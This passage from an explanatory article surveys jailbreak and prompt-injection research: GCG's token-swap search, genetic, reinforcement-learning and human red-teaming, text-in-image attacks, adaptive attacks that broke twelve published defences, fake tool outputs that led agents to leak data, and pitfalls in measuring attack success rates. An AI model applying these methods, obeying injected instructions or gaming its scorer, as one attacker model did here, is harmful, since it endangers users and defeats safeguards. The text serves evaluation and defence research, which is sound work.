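ARCA missed more than two thirds of the cases even with ten times as many tokens as the known solution required. Its low success rate on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was robust. The test was not evidence that Vicuna was weak either, since it used GPT-2 and harmless continuations.

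Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might induce harmful output in an otherwise aligned model. Their reasons were that existing attacks missed solutions known to exist, and that the image attacks had shown that some embeddings make these language models misbehave. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because an image can produce embeddings that no sequence of tokens can.

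### Greedy token search and its successors

Zou and colleagues, who included Carlini and Nasr, confirmed the conjecture later in 2023. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a string of 20 tokens after the harmful request and improves it over 500 steps. In each step, the search does the following:

1. It computes the gradient for every position in the string and uses it to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would lower the loss there.
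2. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which gives 5,120 possible single-token swaps.
3. It picks 512 of these swaps at random and runs the model on each to measure the true loss.
4. It makes the swap with the lowest loss and starts again.

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then tests them on the model to find the best one. An older method, AutoPrompt, worked almost the same way but chose one position in advance and tried replacements only there. With the same number of trials per step, GCG made Vicuna produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, and AutoPrompt did so in 25%. On Llama-2, which was harder to attack, the rates were 57% and 3%. A third method, GBDA, failed in every case on both models.

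Zou and colleagues also searched for a single string that would work with many requests, by adding up the losses for 25 of them. On Llama-2, the resulting string worked for 84% of 100 new requests. These results can't be compared directly with the 8% that ARCA reached on Vicuna, because the targets and conversations differed, but they were enough to confirm the conjecture that such attacks might be possible. They also changed how Qi and colleagues' comparison should be interpreted, because its text attack had used AutoPrompt.

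Later work has tried to fix weaknesses in GCG. GCG shortlists token swaps by multiplying each swap's alignment with the desired direction by the distance it moves the embedding. A swap with an alignment of 0.3 and a distance of 4 scores 1.2, which beats a swap with an alignment of 0.9 and a distance of 1, even though the first moves mostly sideways. *TAO-Attack* (2026) considers direction first. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) keeps GCG's steps but runs many short searches and chooses which results to continue.

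AI agents now design such algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of 33 attack methods and a fixed computing budget. The agents repeatedly wrote a new method, ran it and studied the result. One task was to make a model produce ten random tokens using an input of 15 tokens. The input has room for an instruction to repeat the target, so a solution is known to exist, as in Carlini and colleagues' test. On new targets for one model, the best method by Claude Opus 4.6 had an average loss of 0.26, against 2.45 for the strongest earlier method after automatic tuning. Without further development, it also succeeded in every prompt injection tried on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist them. The best tuned earlier method succeeded in 82%.

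The agents mostly recombined published ideas. In a separate experiment on a safety filter, this was enough to raise the attack success rate on held-out requests from 48% to as much as 80%. An evaluator using the best published method would have missed many of the attacks the agents found.

### Searching without gradients

Many attacks need no gradient. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop common to nearly all attacks: propose some inputs, score them, select the promising ones, and update the inputs or the method that produces them. GCG follows this loop, with token swaps as the proposals and the loss as the score. In the other families of attack, a person or a language model comes up with the proposals.

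A genetic search keeps a population of attacks and makes new ones by altering the old. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a language model writes the alterations. It receives earlier attempts, the target's replies, and a score from 1 to 10 that another model assigns. The score separates near misses from hopeless attempts, which a plain success-or-failure result would not do. The algorithm also stores its best candidates separately by length and diversity, so that one successful style doesn't crowd out the rest.

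Testers can also use reinforcement learning to change the attacking model's weights. Nasr and colleagues gave an attacker model five attempts per session and showed it the target's reply and a score after each attempt. They ran 32 sessions for each case and trained the attacker to favour whatever had scored well. The attacker sometimes learned to exploit the score. Against one defence, it repeated a string many times, which raised the score because language models tend to continue repetitions, but this revealed little about the defence.

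Training on successes can also make an attacker repetitive. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) follows a loop in which an attacker model writes attacks, a judge scores them, and the attacker trains on up to 512 selected examples. In every comparison, starting with the first round, successful attacks were less varied than valid attacks as a whole. An attacker trained this way may become very good at exploiting one weakness while missing others.

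Human testers follow the same loop less formally. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors watched an agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, then revised their text. Shorter successful attacks earned more points. On a shared set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the genetic search succeeded in 69% of them. In 2025 the researchers still considered gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommended the other families of attack. The progress in *Claudini* came later and applies only where the tester has the model's weights.

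### Images that carry the request

An attacker can also put the forbidden request into a picture that anyone can read. The user in the invoice example could type a harmless question and write the real request on the scan. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) uses such a method, which relies on the model's ability to read text in images and requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Other methods lay one picture over another, assemble a scene from several pictures, or rotate the image. In the simplest versions, a person designs one template and applies it to every request, with no search.

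Li, Li and Shao (2026), in *TreeTeaming*, automated the search for new templates. A language model proposes strategies, such as telling a story in comic panels, and arranges them in a tree under broader themes. Another component turns each strategy into pictures and text with 11 tools for rotating, recolouring, joining, generating and editing images. After testing a strategy on 50 requests, the system either refines a promising one or invents a new one. It refines a strategy only if its success rate exceeds

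$$\tau = \max\left\{0.4\left(1 - \frac{N}{15}\right),\ 0.1\right\}$$

where $N$ is the number of strategies so far and 15 is the maximum. With six strategies the threshold is 24%. The bar starts high, which favours new ideas, and falls as the budget runs out. For failed attempts, a language model classifies the reason, for example as a direct refusal or an answer that was not harmful enough, and the next attempt takes this into account.

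*TreeTeaming*, by Li and colleagues, had the highest success rate on 11 of the 12 VLMs tested, including 61.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The exception was GPT-4o, where it reached 87.6% and MML, a fixed method that disguises requests by transforming images, reached 97.8%. But MML failed every time on LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL, possibly because these weaker models could not decode the disguise. *TreeTeaming* succeeded nearly every time on LLaVA-1.5, so a tester who had used only MML would have wrongly ranked LLaVA-1.5 as safer than GPT-4o.

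### What access each method needs

The choice of search method depends on how much of the target model the tester can see.

| Method | Access to the target model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on pixels | Weights and gradients of the whole VLM | Carlini and colleagues |
| Matching an image's embedding | Weights of the image encoder | Shayegani and colleagues |
| Greedy token search | Weights and gradients | Zou and colleagues |
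| Reinforcement learning | Replies, often with token probabilities for the score | Nasr and colleagues |
| Genetic search | Replies | Nasr and colleagues |
| Human testers | Replies | Nasr and colleagues |
| Rendered or composed images | None to make the image, replies to improve it | Li and colleagues |

Someone without the weights can still try a transfer attack. Zou and colleagues optimised several strings on open models and tried them on commercial ones. On GPT-3.5, 87% of requests succeeded with at least one of the strings, compared with 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2. Longer optimisation eventually made transfer worse because the strings became too closely fitted to the open models.

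Images also transfer poorly between models. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes images made with a model's gradients as almost always succeeding on that model but having limited success on others. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes this to overfitting to a single model. It tries to reduce the overfitting by transforming the image during the search and aiming for the meaning of the target text instead of its exact words. According to *Mosaic* (2026), most studies test these images on models similar to the ones used to make them, so their effect on closed commercial models is unclear.

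A company can run PGD on its own closed model, while an outside tester must rely on attacks transferred from other models or on methods that use only the model's replies. Both may report results under full input control, but the company can search far more thoroughly.

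## Is a success rate measured under full control really an upper bound?

A company and an outside tester may both call their results an upper bound on the same model's vulnerability. If the results differ, at least one of them didn't measure the worst case, and often neither did. The true upper bound on what weaker attackers can achieve depends only on the model and the inputs it may receive, whereas a reported rate also depends on how well the testers searched for attacks.

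### Three different rates

Suppose a tester draws up a list of attack goals, $G$, for the invoice assistant. Each goal is something the assistant should refuse to do for anyone, such as writing a particular phishing email. Let $F$ be the set of inputs open to an attacker with full control, and let $S(x,g)$ equal 1 if input $x$ gets the model to fulfil goal $g$, and 0 if it doesn't. The true worst-case rate under full control is the share of goals that at least one input in $F$ achieves:

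$$V_F = \frac{\left|\{g \in G : S(x,g) = 1 \text{ for some } x \in F\}\right|}{|G|}$$

The supplier also has a true worst-case rate. Let $C$ be the set of inputs the supplier can bring about, each consisting of a scan the supplier designed and a question the clerk typed. Replacing $F$ with $C$ in the formula gives this rate, $V_C$.

The measured rate, $M$, is the share of goals for which the tester found a working input.

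The idea that full control covers weaker attackers is a claim about $V_C$ and $V_F$, and it has a short proof. The user can upload any scan that the supplier could make and type any question that the clerk might type, so every input in $C$ is also in $F$. Take any goal that counts towards $V_C$. Some input in $C$ achieves it, and that input is also in $F$, so the goal counts towards $V_F$ as well. This is true of every such goal, and therefore

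$$V_C \leq V_F$$

The same reasoning applies to the tester, who is in effect an attacker limited to the inputs they tried. Those inputs are all in $F$, so $M \leq V_F$. This makes $M$ a lower bound on the true rate under full control. The measured rate can be higher or lower than the supplier's rate, because the supplier may have effective scans that the tester never tried, and the tester may have used text that the supplier can't write.

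In an invented example with 100 goals, an attacker with full control can achieve 40, and one who controls only the image can achieve 30. A tester searches over both text and images and finds working inputs for 25. The tester reports that at most 25% of the goals are at risk, since any real attacker would control less of the input. The table shows how far this figure falls short and what would have happened with a better search.

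| Goals the test achieves | Compared with the user's true rate of 40% | Compared with the supplier's true rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Too low by 15 points | Too low by 5 points |
| 35 | Too low by 5 points | High enough |
| 40 | Exact | High enough |

The tester knows only the number in the first column and can't tell which row applies. A very high result leaves less doubt about $V_F$. If a test achieves 96 of 100 goals, $V_F$ must lie between 96% and 100%, but the supplier's rate could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

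Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that adversarial inputs give a lower bound on a network's error when formal verification isn't possible. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that tests which vary only the input can give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour.

The measured rate makes more sense as an upper bound on how often real attackers will succeed. Testers can often query a model freely, and they may switch off filters that protect the finished product. If no real attacker searches better than the tester, real attackers will succeed less often than the test did. But that condition can stop holding when someone invents a better attack method, even if the model stays the same.

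### Where the containment can break

The proof assumes that both attackers face the same model, have the same goals, and are judged by the same rule for success. It also assumes that $F$ includes every input the weaker attacker could bring about. A tester who puts all hostile material in the user's message leaves out web pages and tool outputs, which reach the model in a different place and under a different label.

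Full input control covers everything the model receives from outside, so a test of it has to include tool outputs. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The attacker can change a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. In one attack, it wrote a fake search result that imitated the target model's reasoning. The target treated this text as its own earlier reasoning and ran a command that sent out simulated private data. A test confined to the user's message might never find such an attack.

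The supplier may not know what the clerk will ask, but this doesn't break the proof. A scan's average success over the clerk's possible questions can't exceed its success with the most favourable question, which the user is free to type:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[S\big((s,q),g\big)\right] \leq \max_{q} S\big((s,q),g\big)$$

Here $s$ is the scan and $q$ the question.

Most chatbots choose each token partly by chance, so the same input can fail once and succeed the next time. Carlini and colleagues suggest counting an input as harmful only if its chance of success exceeds some threshold, $\varepsilon$. In their experiments they avoided the problem by making the models deterministic. Suppose the threshold is 5% and an input succeeds 1% of the time. The input doesn't count towards $V_F$, but a tester who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one success. If the tester counts it,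 the measured rate could rise above the true one. A judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones can have the same effect. The measured rate is a lower bound only if the tester scores attacks correctly and applies the same rule throughout.

### Twelve defences, tested again

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed how far a measured attack success rate can fall below the true one by re-testing 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero, but evaluations in this field typically replayed known attacks or ran general-purpose searches on small budgets. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attack to each defence, using the type of search they expected to work best.

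| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% for both |
| RPO | Adds a defensive prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on examples of attacks | 100% for both |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
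| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the untrusted text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Above 80%, measured as accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 95% |

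Known attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences in the first row. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% in the same setting, so the true upper bound was at least 94 percentage points higher than the developers' figure.

The search beat MELON 76% of the time without being told how the defence worked. Some of its attacks happened to trigger the harmful tool call only when the real user's request was present, so MELON's second run, which lacked that request, looked clean. When the researchers gave the search a full description of MELON, it soon wrote attacks that told the model to ignore the planted instructions if it was only summarising a file, which raised the success rate to 95%.

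The researchers' competition also showed that the automated search missed successful attacks. Competitors beat all 40 challenges, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On the scenarios that both people and the genetic search attempted, relying on the search alone would have understated the true success rate by 31 percentage points.

Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaks. In the other ten tests, the attacker wrote only untrusted material, so these results are indirect evidence about full control. They show that searches often miss working attacks within the threat model they are meant to cover, and a search over a larger set of inputs can miss more. The figures also can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed.

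### What stronger attackers have found since

The newest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether prompt injection has been solved in the latest models. Attacks replayed from a large public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, which gave some reason to think it had been.

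The researchers built 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a user's task and the attacker can add text to the last tool response. The attacker tries to make the agent call a tool for an unrelated purpose. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a set of blood pressure readings. Sixteen attacking agents, in eight teams of two, search for an injection that works. They share notes and see a ranking of the best attempts so far. Each may test 20 injections, for a total of 320. The researchers switched off Google's external defences, so the results concern the models alone.

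They then varied the model that ran the attacking agents:

| Attacking model and number of attempts | Success against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Success against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 attempts | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 attempts | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | 66% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts | 90% | 34% |

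A tester with only the three weaker attackers would have reported that every attack on Gemini 4 Argon failed. The stronger attacker broke the same model in 13 scenarios when given as many attempts as the weaker ones, and in 34 with the full budget.

Even the strongest attacker in this table had room to improve. The attacking agents start with a library of strategies, which the researchers normally kept fixed during a test. In a separate experiment against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the researchers gave Gemini 4 Argon an empty library. It succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 attempts when the library was fixed, and in 95% when it could add each new successful strategy and use it in later scenarios.

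OpenAI's results with GPT-Red support the same conclusion. On scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red found more successful attacks on GPT-5.1 than the human competitors had, and its success rate rose with the number of queries. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, which then resisted every replayed human attack except one that the grader had scored wrongly. When Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 afresh in the same scenarios, it still succeeded slightly less than 4% of the time. These rates are low and show real progress over earlier models, but the replayed attacks alone would have suggested a rate of zero.

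Smaller studies find the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), with the open model Qwen3-4B, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. In *SecOPD* (2026), fixed attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 28.9% of the time and a basic adaptive attack only 5.5%. An attacker model trained against the defence then succeeded 94.0% of the time, almost as often as against an undefended model. The 5.5% result is an example of hardness inversion, since an adaptive attacker could have replayed the fixed attacks.

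Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr found two more cases in which attackers with more knowledge did no better in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). They attacked Qwen3-4B with GCG, which uses the model's weights, and with TAP, in which a second language model writes and revises the attacks using only the target's replies. GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%. They also compared attackers who knew the user's exact task with attackers who had to prepare one injection for many tasks. The less informed attackers did at least as well. Extra knowledge can't reduce what an attacker could achieve, so the better-informed searches must have missed attacks that would have worked.

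Some defences have held up better. The new defence in *SecOPD* held the trained attacker to a 9.0% success rate. The same kind of attacker often broke Meta-SecAlign, so a weak search probably doesn't fully explain the low rate. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another defence, ran an adaptive search that never came close enough to success to learn anything. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues had warned against a similar inference after checking text attacks against solutions found by brute force.

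### When the attacker could simply ask

For prompt injection, the bound has a different problem, which a perfect search would not solve. One of the injection tasks in *AgentDojo* (2024) is to send a security code from the user's inbox to an outside address. An attacker who plants this instruction in an email has to get the agent to obey a stranger, while the owner of the inbox can just type the request. Hofer and colleagues mention that AgentDojo also runs its injection tasks as ordinary user requests, to check that the agent can carry them out.

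Under full control, the attacker also writes the user's message, so the true worst-case rate for such goals is close to 100% for any capable and obedient agent. The inequality still holds, but it only limits the supplier's rate to at most about 100%.

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals because a model that falls for an injection might still refuse an action it recognises as dangerous, and they wanted to keep this second safeguard out of the measurement. At the full budget, their strongest attacker succeeded in 34% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon and 99% against GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. A full-control test would hide this difference, because both models should carry out a harmless request from their user, such as recording blood pressure readings.

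Such a test also can't measure the benefit of defences that separate trusted from untrusted text. If the invoice assistant's developer trains it to ignore all instructions in scans, the supplier's success rate might fall from 30% to zero. But the user can still type the same instructions, so the rate under full control stays near 100%. Spotlighting, StruQ and similar defences work by treating the user's words differently from everyone else's, so they can't stop an attacker who writes the user's words.

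A tester might avoid this by using jailbreak goals, such as getting instructions for making a weapon. The success rate under full control can then be well below 100%, because the model should refuse its user too. But the proof requires both attackers to have the same goal, so a low success rate on weapon instructions doesn't limit how often a supplier can redirect a payment. Kurakin and colleagues accordingly treat jailbreaks and prompt injections as fundamentally different problems, even though some attack methods work for both.

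The bound does apply where prompt injections and jailbreaks overlap. If a supplier's scan tells the assistant to write malware, the model should refuse to do this for anyone, and the user's true success rate is an upper limit on the supplier's. Mia and colleagues also count this kind of injection as a jailbreak. The bound also applies to rules that the developer sets and the user may not override, such as never revealing a PIN.

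For ordinary injections, a more useful worst case lets the attacker write all the untrusted input, including every scan, web page and tool output, while the developer's instructions and the user's honest request stay fixed. The containment proof applies again, because a supplier or an advertiser controls only some of this material. A defence that kept the model to its user's task would now lower the true rate. Testers would still have to try a realistic range of honest requests, because whether an injection works may depend on the request.

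### Attackers who do more than write inputs

The proof doesn't cover attackers who can do more than choose inputs for a single conversation. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change its weights, and some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models.

Che and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on 65 versions of an open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The modified versions had undergone unlearning, training meant to remove knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. The original model correctly answered 70% of the questions on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge. The modified version they scored highest overall answered 26% correctly, which is close to guessing. The most effective of five input attacks raised this to 28%, and the most effective tampering attack raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning recovered most of the lost knowledge within 16 training steps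 in the versions that remained generally useful.

Che and colleagues also propose using tampering to estimate how well unknown input attacks might work. They compare this to testing a building under greater loads than it should ever bear. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five input attacks. It also matched or beat a separate attack, which the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore gives a more cautious estimate than a search over inputs, but the exceptions show that it isn't a guaranteed upper bound. The tests also covered only variants of a single small model.

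OpenAI used a similar approach before releasing its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Further training reduced the larger model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%. The researchers then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Overall, the model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold.

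This makes the question what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, rather than whether an attacker can get round a refusal. For o3, the researchers used a version without refusals as a stand-in for the most an attacker could achieve through jailbreaks. If a model can't solve a problem even when it doesn't refuse, a jailbreak is unlikely to help. The estimate still depends on how well the testers bring out the model's abilities. The researchers acknowledge that they understated the worst case for rival open-weight models because they didn't fine-tune them.

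An attacker can also split the work between models without bypassing any model's safeguards. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tried to produce working programs with a deliberate security hole. They asked a strong model, Claude 3 Opus, for an ordinary secure program, then had a weaker model, Llama 2 70B, add the hole. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, compared with about 3% for the weaker model alone and 0% for the stronger one alone. Claude's requests and answers were all harmless, so no test of its refusals would reveal a failure.

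This threat model lets the attacker choose both a model and a prompt at each step, using everything produced so far. It reduces to the single-model case when only one model is available. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) improved on the method by dividing tasks into more pieces and training the model that divides them. When a model would answer the original question directly, splitting the task worsened the results. The attacker's gain therefore came from getting help that the strong model would otherwise have refused.

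An attacker can also give the pieces to one model in separate sessions. Drawing on earlier work, Kurakin and colleagues point out that listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are routine jobs. Together they amount to a ransomware attack. $S(x,g)$ is 0 for each session, because no single session fulfils the goal.

### Could a proof replace the search?

A search finds inputs that succeed, so it gives only a lower bound on the true success rate. An upper bound requires showing, for some goals, that no permitted input succeeds, including inputs nobody has tried. Formal verification aims to prove this mathematically. If it could rule out success for 55 of the 100 goals in the invented example, the true rate under full control would be at most 45%. Since the tester succeeded on 25 goals, the true rate would be between 25% and 45%. The 45% would also be a valid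 upper bound for the supplier.

No one can check every input because, as Che and colleagues note, there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Even trying every combination of synonyms in a given text quickly becomes infeasible as the text gets longer, according to *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025). Verification tools instead analyze whole regions of inputs at once, for example by calculating the range of outputs that a range of inputs can produce.

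These tools don't scale to large models either. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) explains that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, a class of problems for which nobody has found a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. In practice, the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the network, and language models have billions of parameters. The researchers had to use smaller models to compare their statistical method with an exact one, because the exact method couldn't handle large ones.

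Statistical methods work on larger models because they estimate the probability of failure from a sample of inputs, without providing certainty. This is useful when inputs vary by accident, but an attacker needs only one input that works. If one image in a trillion causes a jailbreak, a million random images have about a one-in-a-million chance of including it, while projected gradient descent may find it in a few hundred steps.

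Proofs that cover only small changes are easier, but an attacker with full control isn't limited to small changes. Looser versions of the bound in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* could allow attacks that sometimes go further, but the paper doesn't use these as rigorous results. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead explores how language models relate to simpler computing machines whose behaviour mathematicians already understand well. This research does not yet provide a way to certify a deployed model.

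Verification also requires an exact definition of failure, such as the rule Carlini and colleagues used, which counted an answer as toxic if it contained a chosen word. "Dangerous advice" has no such definition, and testers usually have another language model decide what counts. Any proof about the tested model would then be only as reliable as those decisions.

Actions are easier to define than harmful text. A developer could put a short program between the invoice assistant and the bank that blocks payments to any account not on an approved list. Engineers can check the program completely, and its rule applies whatever the model has read. The program doesn't stop a supplier from getting the assistant to mislead the clerk, and an attacker might still get a false account onto the list. CaMeL and Progent are more general systems that enforce rules on an agent's actions from outside the model.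 *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to attack them adaptively, with full knowledge of their rules, and leaves open whether they would withstand such attacks.

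## How much evidence does an attack success rate carry?

Without a proof, evaluators have to judge a model by whether their searches found attacks. The measured success rate is only a lower bound on the worst-case rate, but it is still evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how the testers counted successes and how well the same attack would have worked against a safer model.

### What the number estimates

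Chouldechova and colleagues compare red-teaming to a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years, versus 40% on the old one, doctors use these figures to estimate survival among everyone who might take either drug. A red-team test likewise uses a sample of goals to estimate how often an attack would succeed on goals of that kind.

The threat model defines this quantity. With a success criterion $s$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of harmful requests and a single attempt per goal, it is

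$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(R, P) = 1\right]$$

where $P$ is a harmful request and $R$ is the model's response when the attacker pursues it under the threat model's conditions. Testers can't observe $s$ or $\mathcal{D}$ directly, so they use a judge and a list of requests instead.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, for example, would fail this requirement. The second is valid measurement, which means that the test must measure the quantity it is meant to measure.

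A list of requests can fail the second requirement. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one of them asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly violate it in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but some of the responses they counted as successes may not have violated the policy.

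These requirements matter less to a tester who only wants to show that a failure exists. One harmful response does that, whatever the percentage.

### Counting goals and counting tries

Despite its name, an attack success rate usually gives the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. The difference grows with the number of tries. If each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

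$$1-(1-0.02)^{50} \approx 0.64$$

The same attack on the same model therefore scores 2% per try or 64% per goal. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports the success rate per try. Its strongest attack, a search that adapts to the model's replies, succeeded in 8.52% of tries on Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.02% on Claude Fable 5. These figures can't be compared with rates per goal, because the share of goals the attack achieved at least once could be much higher.

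Chouldechova and colleagues found such a mismatch in a comparison by Huang and colleagues. Huang's team reported that generation exploitation, which varies settings such as the randomness of the model's word choice, succeeded on 89% of requests, while GCG succeeded on 31%. But generation exploitation drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, whereas GCG optimised its string for 500 steps and then drew only one response. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 would be 98%.

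The table shows four common ways to count.

| Counting rule | What the percentage means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | Share of all attempts that succeed | *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* |
| One response per goal | Share of goals achieved by a single response | GCG in Huang and colleagues' comparison |
| At least one of $K$ | Share of goals achieved by any of $K$ responses | Generation exploitation, with $K = 392$ |
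| One attack for all goals | Share of goals that the same attack text achieves | Zou and colleagues' string for Llama-2 |

Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses per request under each of 49 settings to see what the settings contributed. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time under almost all settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Higher temperatures lowered the success rate for many requests but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero for others, and with enough repetition that small chance was sufficient to produce a success.

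They then tried repetition without any jailbreak, sending Llama 2 7B the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' study and drawing 50 responses to each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Still, a new jailbreak that gets 50 tries should have to do better than sending the plain request 50 times.

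The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attacks on the open model Vicuna. One repeatedly rewrites the request, and the other, DeepInception, hides it in a science-fiction story. When rewriting could run five searches and DeepInception got one response, rewriting had a success rate of 64% and DeepInception 32%. With one search for rewriting and five responses for DeepInception, the rates were 16% and 66%. The two setups also differed in how rewriting searched, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

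The 64% in the first calculation also assumes that all goals are equally hard. Suppose instead that each try has a 20% chance of success on 10 of 100 goals and no chance on the other 90. The average chance is still 2%, but 50 tries will achieve only about 10% of the goals. Real data usually fall between these extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the failure rate on any single goal falls exponentially with repeated tries, while the average over many goals can fall much more slowly because some goals are very hard.

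Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this to predict the results of larger attacks. They assume that the chances for different goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $a$ and $b$. For a large number of tries, $N$, the share of goals achieved is then approximately

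$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\, N^{-a}$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. If $a$ is 0.5, making four times as many tries halves the share of goals that still resist. From 100 tries per goal, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats a goal with no success in 100 tries as impossible, was off by 12.04 points.

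*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow such a clean power law and fits a different distribution. Two curves that match up to 1,000 tries can diverge well before a million, so predictions about very persistent attackers are uncertain.

### When the judge is wrong

Nguyen and colleagues used several automated judges to score attacks on three open models. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by a program that looks for phrases of refusal, but 2.7% when judged by a language model that scores how specific and convincing the answer is. Of the 50 Vicuna responses they reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English. Which judge was stricter also depended on the attack. A third judge, a trained classifier, rated this attack far higher than the language model did, but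 rated another attack, DeepInception, at 0%, compared with the language model's 37.3%.

Judge errors can create a difference between two equally safe models. For one response per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected result as

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Suppose an attack actually succeeds half the time on each of two models. On the first model, the judge catches 76% of harmful responses and flags 16% of harmless ones, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each model, yet the second looks much less safe.

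In one set of published results, changing the judge reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable. An attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet under a ChatGPT judge.

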